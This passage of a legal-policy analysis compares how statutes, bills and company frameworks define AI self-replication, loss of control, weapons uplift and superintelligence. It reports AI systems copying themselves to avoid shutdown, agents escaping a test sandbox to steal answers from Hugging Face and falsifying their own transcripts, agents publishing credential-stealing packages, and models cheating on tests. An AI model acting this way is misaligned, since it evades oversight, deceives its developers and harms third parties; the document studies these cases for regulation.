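In the main Fudan and Palisade experiments, researchers told the systems to replicate and then gave them no further help. The Beijing wording allows copying only if a human both approves and assists, so it would not allow these copies. A law that required only explicit human authorisation would allow them.

Pan and colleagues also tested a system without any such instruction. They gave it an unrelated task during which it could learn that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself to another device. This copying would be unlawful under either wording.

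An exception for copying that a person has approved does not fit well into a ban on a capability. A system that can copy itself when told to can generally also do so without being told, so the exception would excuse very little. It might help a developer that had locked the system so no copy could start until a person entered a key. The exception is more useful in a ban on the act of copying, because a court can ask whether somebody approved a particular copy.

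The same distinction applies to refusals. In Palisade's main test, Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs. It succeeded in 19% of the remaining runs, or 7% of all runs. The 19% figure is the right one for a ban on a capability, because somebody could train the refusals away.

The harder cases involve broad instructions. Suppose a shop tells an agent to keep its website running over a busy weekend and gives it access to a cloud account. Traffic rises, and the agent starts ten more instances of itself to answer customers. These are running copies with the same functionality, possibly on separate machines, and no human approved any of them individually. Conventional software such as Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, can also start more copies of an application when demand rises. Air and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, over half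 of the language models tested tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a Kubernetes system. Some operators would consider such replication a fault, and others would want it.

A law that required separate approval for each copy would prevent this kind of automatic scaling. If the law treated a broad instruction as approval for whatever seemed necessary, an agent could copy itself to a stranger's server to keep the shop's website up. A drafter could avoid both results by limiting approval to a certain number of copies in a certain place. The shop might authorise up to fifty copies on machines it controls, and any copy elsewhere would need separate approval.

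Such a limit would also permit research. In Palisade's most ambitious run, a researcher gave one instruction, and the agent then spread to three more machines in under three hours without further human involvement. The researchers had rented all the machines, so they could have authorised those copies in advance.

### Legal wordings of loss of control

An AI system can escape control without copying itself, so several laws and bills refer to control directly. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, but only if this could contribute to harm on the law's catastrophic scale. The law also requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but it does not define control in either provision.

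The word "or" in "developer or user" adds to the uncertainty. If a thief steals a model and it does everything the thief asks, the developer has lost control of it but the thief, who is now its user, has not. The developer might argue that the model has not "evaded" anything, because the thief took it.

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is a bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

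- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals other than those people intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last of these mentions harm. A chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator has set a limit of 100 has deviated from a rule, which, read literally, makes this a loss-of-control scenario. The bill would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test how likely advanced systems are to cause such incidents. It would forbid developers to deploy these systems without taking part, but it does not ban the systems themselves. A broad definition does limited damage there because officials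 can decide which incidents are worth testing for. In a criminal ban, the same seven items would cover practically every AI system on the market.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, takes a third approach by including "loss of control" of a frontier model among its "critical safety incidents" without defining the phrase or requiring harm. The bill also uses the phrase "evading control" under catastrophic risk, where the thresholds for deaths and damage are the same as California's. A court would probably have to decide whether the two phrases mean different things.

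Control could mean that a system follows its instructions, that it stays within its technical limits, or that people can stop it. A runaway agent might fail all three conditions, but many systems fail only one or two.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sets out the legally relevant facts. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been measuring their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out of that environment and took the test answers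 from Hugging Face.

OpenAI has described the agents' actions as "unintended" and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It neither told the agents to act this way nor foresaw that they would, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). A ban that required intent would therefore probably not apply to the company. A ban on replication would not apply either, because stealing test answers does not involve copying the model.

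Arnold and Llerena applied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use. Three of the definition's four categories require kinds of harm that the breach did not cause. The remaining category covers deception of the developer, and applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

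When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It has since emerged that some falsified transcripts of their own activity, as Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Institute for Law & AI, October 2026). This makes deception considerably easier to establish. The condition about evaluations is arguably met too, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to provoke an escape.

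The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to prove. Nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited, so a prosecutor would have to show that the episode revealed a materially greater chance of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. The prosecutor would also first have to show that SB 53 applies, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to LawAI, public information does not confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the episode exceeded that figure.

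The Senate bill's definition would easily cover the breach, since the agents operated far beyond the scope OpenAI intended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would depend on what counts as a loss of control, which the act does not define. The agents overcame the limits meant to contain them, which many people would call a loss of control. If OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, it could reply that it had not lost control. To judge that reply, a court would need to know how quickly OpenAI noticed the problem and how hard it was to stop.

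The verb matters in another case from the same month, in which Anthropic disclosed that its models had also compromised real systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the environment connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The Senate bill's definition would apply because they operated beyond the intended scope, but they did not "evade" control to reach the internet, since nothing was blocking it.

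European data protection law avoids this difficulty by defining a personal data breach without mentioning the attacker. The definition covers a breach of security that leads, for example, to unauthorised access to personal data. HSF Kramer concludes that the duty to report a breach is the same whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

### The gap in the EU's definition of a serious incident

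The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models to the European AI Office. An incident counts as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

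Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach may not fit this definition. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. The definition fits the breach poorly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

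The European Commission has tried to fill the gap by interpretation. Its guidelines extend the term "serious incident" to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" as examples. The words "related to the model" suggest an attack on the model, but LawAI relies on the prefix "self-" to argue that the model can also be the attacker. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording. This reading is sensible for a duty meant to inform regulators about new dangers, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts.

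It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way, which gives regulators a stronger argument that the Act applies than if only the unreleased model had been involved.

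OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch think the uncertain definition may be part of the reason.

A California executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI has proposed replacing most of the current definition's conditions with observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack. Developers would have to report these events even if no harm resulted. The cyberattack criterion would arguably also have covered Anthropic's misconfigured test, where there was no barrier to circumvent.

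These events are much easier to establish than a loss of control, but they suit a reporting duty better than a ban. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena note, so developers might have many minor circumventions to report. Each report would be a small burden, but if the same wording defined a prohibited system, one successful workaround in a laboratory test could make a model unlawful.

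## Defining help with weapons of mass destruction

A ban on helping people build weapons has to account for who is being helped as well as what the AI system does, unlike a ban on self-replication, which only has to describe what the system does. An explanation that is useless to a chemistry professor might get a chemistry student past the point where they were stuck.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that is due to the AI, measured against a stated baseline. A complete legal definition would specify five elements: the class of weapon, the kind of help, the person who receives it, the baseline, and how much uplift is too much. Most existing texts do not specify at least one of these.

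### Assistance in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to harm large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. AGORA's copy of the law does not define "expert-level" or any of the weapons, although treaties define chemical and biological weapons. The law also does not specify who receives the help.

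"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not how much it adds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which non-experts planned attacks with help from an unreleased model. Specialists rated the help expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the class of weapon. Yet the model materially improved on what people could do with a search engine only for radiological weapons. A model could therefore meet California's wording while adding little to what its users could find elsewhere.

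The wording may also miss help that matters. Someone with little training might need only an explanation that a good doctoral student could give, which is one step below expert level on the specialists' scale.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, does not require the assistance to be expert-level. It covers even elementary assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing any of the same weapons. It also covers cyber weapons, which it does not define.

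But a chatbot on general release is itself available to the public, so on a literal reading its help would never count. A court would probably reject that reading, because the provision would then cover very little. The court would have more trouble with a company that could show a competitor's free model already gave the same help.

Both texts also fail to cover help with stealing or buying a finished weapon, because that is not help with creating or developing one. They would still cover any later help with releasing the weapon.

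### The companies' thresholds

SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the companies' definitions have some practical importance. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for non-novel weapons covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

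A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. Its "High" threshold covers models that give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A further threshold, "Critical", includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

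Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, refers to all four classes of weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage, so it also depends on how many people might try. The other companies' thresholds depend only on what a given person or team could do.

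| Text | Weapons | Help with | Person helped | Baseline | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Creation or release | Anyone | Public sources other than foundation models | "Expert-level" |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, plus cyber | Development or release | Anyone | Publicly available assistance | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Chemical, biological | Creating or obtaining, and deploying | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | "Significantly" |
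| Anthropic, novel weapons | Chemical, biological | The whole process, from design to deployment | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, "High" | Known chemical and biological threats | Creation | People with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Unspecified "reference scenarios" | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |

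The entries for degree are the weakest. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly help" is open to the same objection.

Which weapons a definition covers also matters. Anthropic's thresholds leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI treats them only as a subject for research. Yet Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons. They tested only one model, so the result may not hold for other companies' models, but it is a reason to test each class separately.

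A legislature could borrow these definitions, but it should not rely on companies to keep them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reports that the fourth revised the threshold for novel weapons. The companies also keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal duties. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate document, and OpenAI does so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A company that departs from its voluntary policy therefore does not necessarily break the law.

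### Information that is already public

SB 53 does not count risks from information that the public can get in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that runs a chatbot. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), SB 53's exclusion was one of several exemptions that lawmakers added to address opponents' concerns. Without it, a company might have to treat a model as dangerous for repeating information from an encyclopedia.

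The condition about foundation models prevents one careless release from exempting every later model. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that gives dangerous help, and a competitor then prepares to release a model that gives the same help. The competitor cannot use the open model as its public source. The disadvantage is that the law may count a risk from a model that adds nothing to what an attacker can already download.

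Google uses a baseline without generative AI to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. When it separately decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may also consider whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards. Considering those models describes the added risk more accurately, but a careless competitor can then make it easier for Google to justify a release.

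The condition becomes harder to apply as AI-written text spreads. If somebody posts a model's answer on a website, a company could argue that the website is the source, and a prosecutor could argue that the source is still a foundation model. Often nobody will know whether a person or a model wrote the page. A drafter could count only information that was public before a certain date, but that would also exclude everything scientists have published since.

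The word "information" causes a larger problem, because much of a chatbot's help consists of selecting public facts and applying them. Suppose 500 papers cover a subject, but only six bear on a person's problem and two of those are wrong. Every fact is public, but a novice could spend months looking for the four useful papers. If a model picks them out and puts the steps in order, the company can find a public source for each sentence of the answer, but a prosecutor would compare the whole answer with public sources and might find nothing like it.

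The words "substantially similar form" somewhat support the prosecutor, since scattered facts differ in form from ordered instructions. A court could still reasonably decide either way.

Troubleshooting fits the exclusion less well. A user might describe a failed attempt, perhaps with a photograph, and ask what went wrong. A textbook may explain the general cause, but no public source contains a diagnosis of that particular attempt. Gupta and colleagues count this help as uplift. They are concerned with models that reduce the time, skill and judgement a person needs to turn dispersed information into a plan.

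A drafter could limit the exclusion to cases where the model only reproduces public information. The exclusion would then rarely apply, because almost every chatbot answer selects and combines material. A law with a clear baseline might not need the exclusion at all. If help counts only when it improves a person's chances beyond what public sources allow, repeating an encyclopedia does not count.

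### Relative and absolute uplift

Once the law has fixed the task, the person and the baseline, there are two simple ways to express the degree of uplift:

- Relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI
- Absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose a model raises novices' success rate at some task from 5% to 10%, and experts' from 60% to 75%. The relative uplift is larger for novices (2, versus 1.25 for experts), but the absolute uplift is larger for experts (15 percentage points, versus 5 for novices). A law that prohibited "doubling a person's chance of success" would apply to this model because of its effect on novices, while a law that prohibited an increase of at least 10 percentage points would apply because of its effect on experts.

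Relative uplift is a poor measure when hardly anyone succeeds without help. An increase from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 is a fivefold uplift, although nearly everyone still fails. If nobody succeeds without help, relative uplift is undefined because the formula divides by zero, even though a model that makes an impossible task possible is exactly what legislators worry about.

Absolute uplift avoids this problem, but it can make a model look harmless when many people might use it. In the example, the model would add about 50 successes if 1,000 novices tried and about 3 if 20 experts tried.

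Either measure also requires a trial large enough to detect the difference. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that is not there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that is (the power). The number of people in each of two equal groups is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without AI, p₁ is the rate with it, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. For the novices, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and 860 in total. For the experts, it gives about 150 per group. The novices' doubling is therefore harder to prove than the experts' smaller proportional gain.

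### What the trials found

AI models do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

Novices also do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they have AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of difficult problems. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

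The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, which suggests that many novices did not use them well. A test of what ordinary novices achieve would therefore not suit a law that defines a capability by what a competent user can get from a model.

The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together approximated the work of producing a virus. They were taught only safety and how to use AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous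 requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, a relative uplift of 0.79. The confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models greatly reducing people's chances or more than doubling them.

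Other measures were more favourable to the models. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated a relative uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

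For one routine task, whether the result was statistically significant depended on which participants the analysis included. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the difference narrowly missed significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. If a statute prohibited "statistically significant uplift" in that task without specifying the analysis, the developer and the regulator could each cite the same trial in their favour.

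The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

Gupta and colleagues published a larger study in July 2026, but it tested planning rather than laboratory work. The 527 participants were non-experts with some relevant education but no degree in the subject, though the nuclear group had no minimum education requirement. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another used only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved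 the model.

The researchers called uplift "material" if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range, both for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans that they revised with it. Only the radiological results met this standard. On a scale from 0% to 100%, it requires a difference of at least 10 percentage points, so the experts' uplift in the example above would qualify but the novices' would not.

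For at least one class of weapon, the model significantly improved one type of plan and significantly worsened the other. A law would therefore have to specify whether it covers help with starting a plan, help with improving one, or either. Requiring both, as the study did, makes a finding of uplift more reliable, but it could exclude a model that is dangerous only when used by people who already have a plan.

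After this test, the developers trained the model further and strengthened its filters, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds. A ban on the underlying capability would still require a test with the safeguards removed.

### What a legislator could take from them

These studies suggest that a law should not treat a high score on a written test as proof that a model helps people make weapons, because the computer-based and laboratory results differed greatly. The law should specify the user's training and the baseline for comparison, since both strongly affect the result. It should also allow evidence of partial progress, because final success was too rare in the laboratory trial to show much.

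The laboratory trial does not show that current models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The participants were novices working alone, and they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process. A trained team might gain more or less from a model. Gupta and colleagues' results are more recent, but nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are specialists' estimates of what would have happened.

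A legislator also cannot convert uplift in a trial directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This estimate is only a judgement, but it is plausible that risk would not rise in proportion to uplift, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone tries to cause one and on steps that the trial left out.

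### Should the law give a number?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts and later analysis, argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" correctly identify an area of concern but lack the quantities needed for consistent enforcement. Two regulators could read the same trial and disagree about whether an uplift of 1.4 is meaningful, and a developer could not know in advance which was right.

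They also expect the baseline to become harder to establish, because as people use AI for more of their work, there will be fewer records of what attackers can do without it. Researchers may then have to recruit people and keep them from using AI, as Hong and colleagues did by blocking AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group reported occasionally using AI to help them study. A baseline fixed at 2021 or 2023 has the advantage of staying constant, but the conditions it describes become harder to recreate each year.

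Drafters nevertheless have good reason to describe the degree of uplift in words rather than as a number. The results of the studies above range from 0.79 to 4.16, mainly because the researchers measured different things. A number in a statute would mean little without a detailed test for measuring it. Once companies knew both, they could train a model to score just below the limit, or choose participants who were unlikely to benefit.

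A numerical test could also be too slow. If 860 novices each attended as many sessions as the participants in the laboratory trial, they would spend about 134,000 hours in total. AI companies released two new models during that trial, and its results appeared six months after it ended. If a regulator had to prove a doubling from 5% to 10% before acting, the model would already have been in use for a long time.

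Anthropic wrote in its policy that it could not yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead present a strong argument that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best access to the model. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a good assessment, and suggests that independent third parties judge these arguments.

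The criticism by Jackson and colleagues is strongest where a breach is a crime. The case for a threshold defined in words is stronger in a licensing system, where an official can weigh several kinds of evidence and ask for more. Even without a number, a drafter could make "meaningful uplift" less vague by specifying a person with an undergraduate science education, a baseline of the internet without generative AI, and help that includes troubleshooting. The official would still have to decide how much help is too much, but the developer would know which comparison to make.

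## Defining superintelligence and automated AI research

Unlike bans on replication or on help with weapons, which each cover one dangerous ability, a ban on superintelligence limits how capable an AI system may be overall. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word usually refers to a theoretical AI that surpasses even "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning. Legislators who use the term in a ban have to turn that loose idea into a test of whether a system is too capable.

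### Three attempts at a definition

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative tests. A system would count as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

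The bill that they introduced on 23 September has narrower wording, under which matching human performance is no longer enough for a system to be covered. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

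The definition in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Congress, requires an AI to have all three of the following characteristics. It must be able to work autonomously "for long stretches of time" towards broad objectives. It must match or exceed humans in most domains or tasks. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The definition also includes an AI that somebody could easily modify to have these characteristics, as does the Sanders–Casar summary.

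A draft treaty published with a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone defines superintelligence only by the danger it poses. The definition covers any AI whose abilities are so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

| | Sanders–Casar summary | Sanders–Casar bill | S. 2938 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds humans | Exceeds humans | Matches or exceeds humans | Far enough beyond humans to destroy humanity |
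| Breadth | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks | "Most" domains or tasks | None stated |
| Danger | Alternative test: could disempower humanity | Alternative test: could destroy or disempower humanity | Also required: might modify itself to escape control | The whole test |
| Legal effect | Ban | Ban | Testing and policy options | Limits on AI development |

A definition covers more systems when meeting any one of its tests is enough than when a system must meet them all. A system that outperforms people at most office work but cannot act alone for more than an hour would be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill but fall outside the definition in S. 2938.

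The self-modification requirement in S. 2938 narrows the definition less than it seems to. The AI need only be able to enable software to "potentially exhibit" the capacity to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" circumvent control. A developer would find it very hard to show that its coding agent lacked even this potential. The definition also refers to "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", and a court would have to decide whether those words add a fourth requirement or just describe the third.

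### Models already on sale

The wording about human performance may cover products that millions of people use. The word "match" in the original summary includes artificial general intelligence, which falls short of superintelligence in the usual sense. The phrase "a broad range" could mean ten kinds of task or a thousand.

None of the wordings specifies which humans the model is compared with, either. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks. The model beats the median adult on 90, the median professional in the relevant field on 60, and the best person in the world on 15. Under the original summary, it might be illegal on any of these comparisons, because even 15 tasks could be a broad range if they run from translation to tax law. Under the bill as introduced, it would be illegal if compared with the median adult or professional, but legal if compared with the best person.

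The result also depends on who writes the list of domains. A regulator could count chemistry as one domain or as fifty, and "most" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the total number.

Models were outperforming people on difficult tests well before the bill. OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on written questions in early 2025, and an OpenAI model won a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer facing a criminal ban would not want to rely on the argument that tests are a poor guide to performance at work. It could cite the laboratory trial in which AI models gave novices little measurable help, but today's models are much stronger.

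Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the bill's sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives this some support. It says the ban would also cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", and it justifies the bill by listing recent cases in which AI systems escaped human control.

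The bill's treatment of early signs of superintelligence is less clear. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design weapons of mass destruction, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

If the characteristics listed in the bill are grounds for a ban, the bill covers much of the current market. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI was already selling one of the models they ran on. If officials only use the list to decide which systems to examine more closely, it is sensible, because they can tolerate false alarms.

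### A test that nobody could safely run

The draft treaty's definition would not cover ordinary products, but no inspector could show that a system met it. Experts could ask a model for a plan to destroy humanity and judge whether the plan was sound. But the definition also requires that the system be able to carry out the plan, and the only direct proof would be the system doing so.

Success would also depend on things outside the system, such as vaccine stocks, power grid security and how quickly people respond. An unchanged model could meet the definition one year and fail it the next because governments had improved their defences.

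Inspectors could test some of the necessary steps, such as working alone for weeks, acquiring money or evading shutdown. As with RepliBench, the UK's tests for self-replication, the results could help clear a system but could not prove a breach, because a developer could always point to a step that nobody had tested.

Disempowerment is a lower threshold than destruction, but its meaning is less certain. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, a system that could run an effective disinformation campaign might count as able to "undermine" the U.S. government. A court could instead read that phrase as only an example of disempowering humanity, and find that weakening one government does not disempower humanity.

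The draft treaty largely avoids the need to prove that someone is trying to build superintelligence by presuming it of anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission. Those limits therefore determine who has broken the treaty, while the definition of superintelligence explains its purpose. S. 2938 needs no such proof because it does not ban superintelligence. It would have the Energy Department assess how close the tested systems might come to superintelligence and propose ways to prevent it, possibly including nationalisation.

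### Bans on AI that improves AI

The Beijing statement's line on self-improvement would apply at an earlier stage. Many researchers worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same faster. A ban on automated AI research would aim to stop this process before it produced a superintelligence, but the drafter would have to distinguish a prohibited automated AI researcher from a permitted programming tool.

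*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives two widely different definitions. The one used in its interviews covers AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which arguably includes a good coding assistant. The other, taken from an earlier author, requires a system that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A system that did nine tenths of the work would not qualify, even if it made research several times faster.

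In interviews with 25 researchers, 17 described a gradual progression in which AI systems first make programmers faster, then take over parts of a research project, and eventually run whole projects. If a legislature banned only the last stage, a company could stay outside the ban by keeping one employee to choose between experiments that the AI had designed. One participant saw no sharp boundary and expected the effect of automation to resemble an increase in the supply of labour.

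### Thresholds based on speed

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid this problem by measuring how fast research advances. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement if it causes a generational improvement (such as from o1 to o3) in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet the threshold, which brings back the problem of comparison with humans. The threshold appears to remain in effect, since OpenAI still uses the framework.

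The framework suggests four weeks as a fifth of the 2024 time, but the figure depends on which events mark the start and end of that time. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. From the preview, it was 14 weeks to the announcement and 31 to the release, so a fifth is about three weeks or about six.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms:

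growth in effective compute = growth in computing power × growth in algorithmic efficiency

If a company uses 5 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 7 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 35-fold. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew by roughly this much per year, on average, from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic's threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or 35 × 35 = 1,225 times (roughly 1,000). A company with only 5 times as much computing power would need algorithms 245 times as efficient to reach 1,225.

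Squaring the yearly figure also magnifies any error in it. Two years of growth is 625-fold if the true yearly average was 25-fold, and 2,500-fold if it was 50-fold. Anthropic has since revised its policy repeatedly, so the 2025 formula may no longer apply to the company.

To apply either threshold, a regulator would need the company's internal records, including when each model's training started and finished, how much computing power it used, and how successive models scored on the same tests. To measure algorithmic efficiency, someone would have to train models with the old and new methods and compare how much computing power each needed to reach the same score.

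Release dates would not be enough, because companies may keep their best research models to themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer on this, half expected companies to keep such models private and a fifth expected public release. One predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

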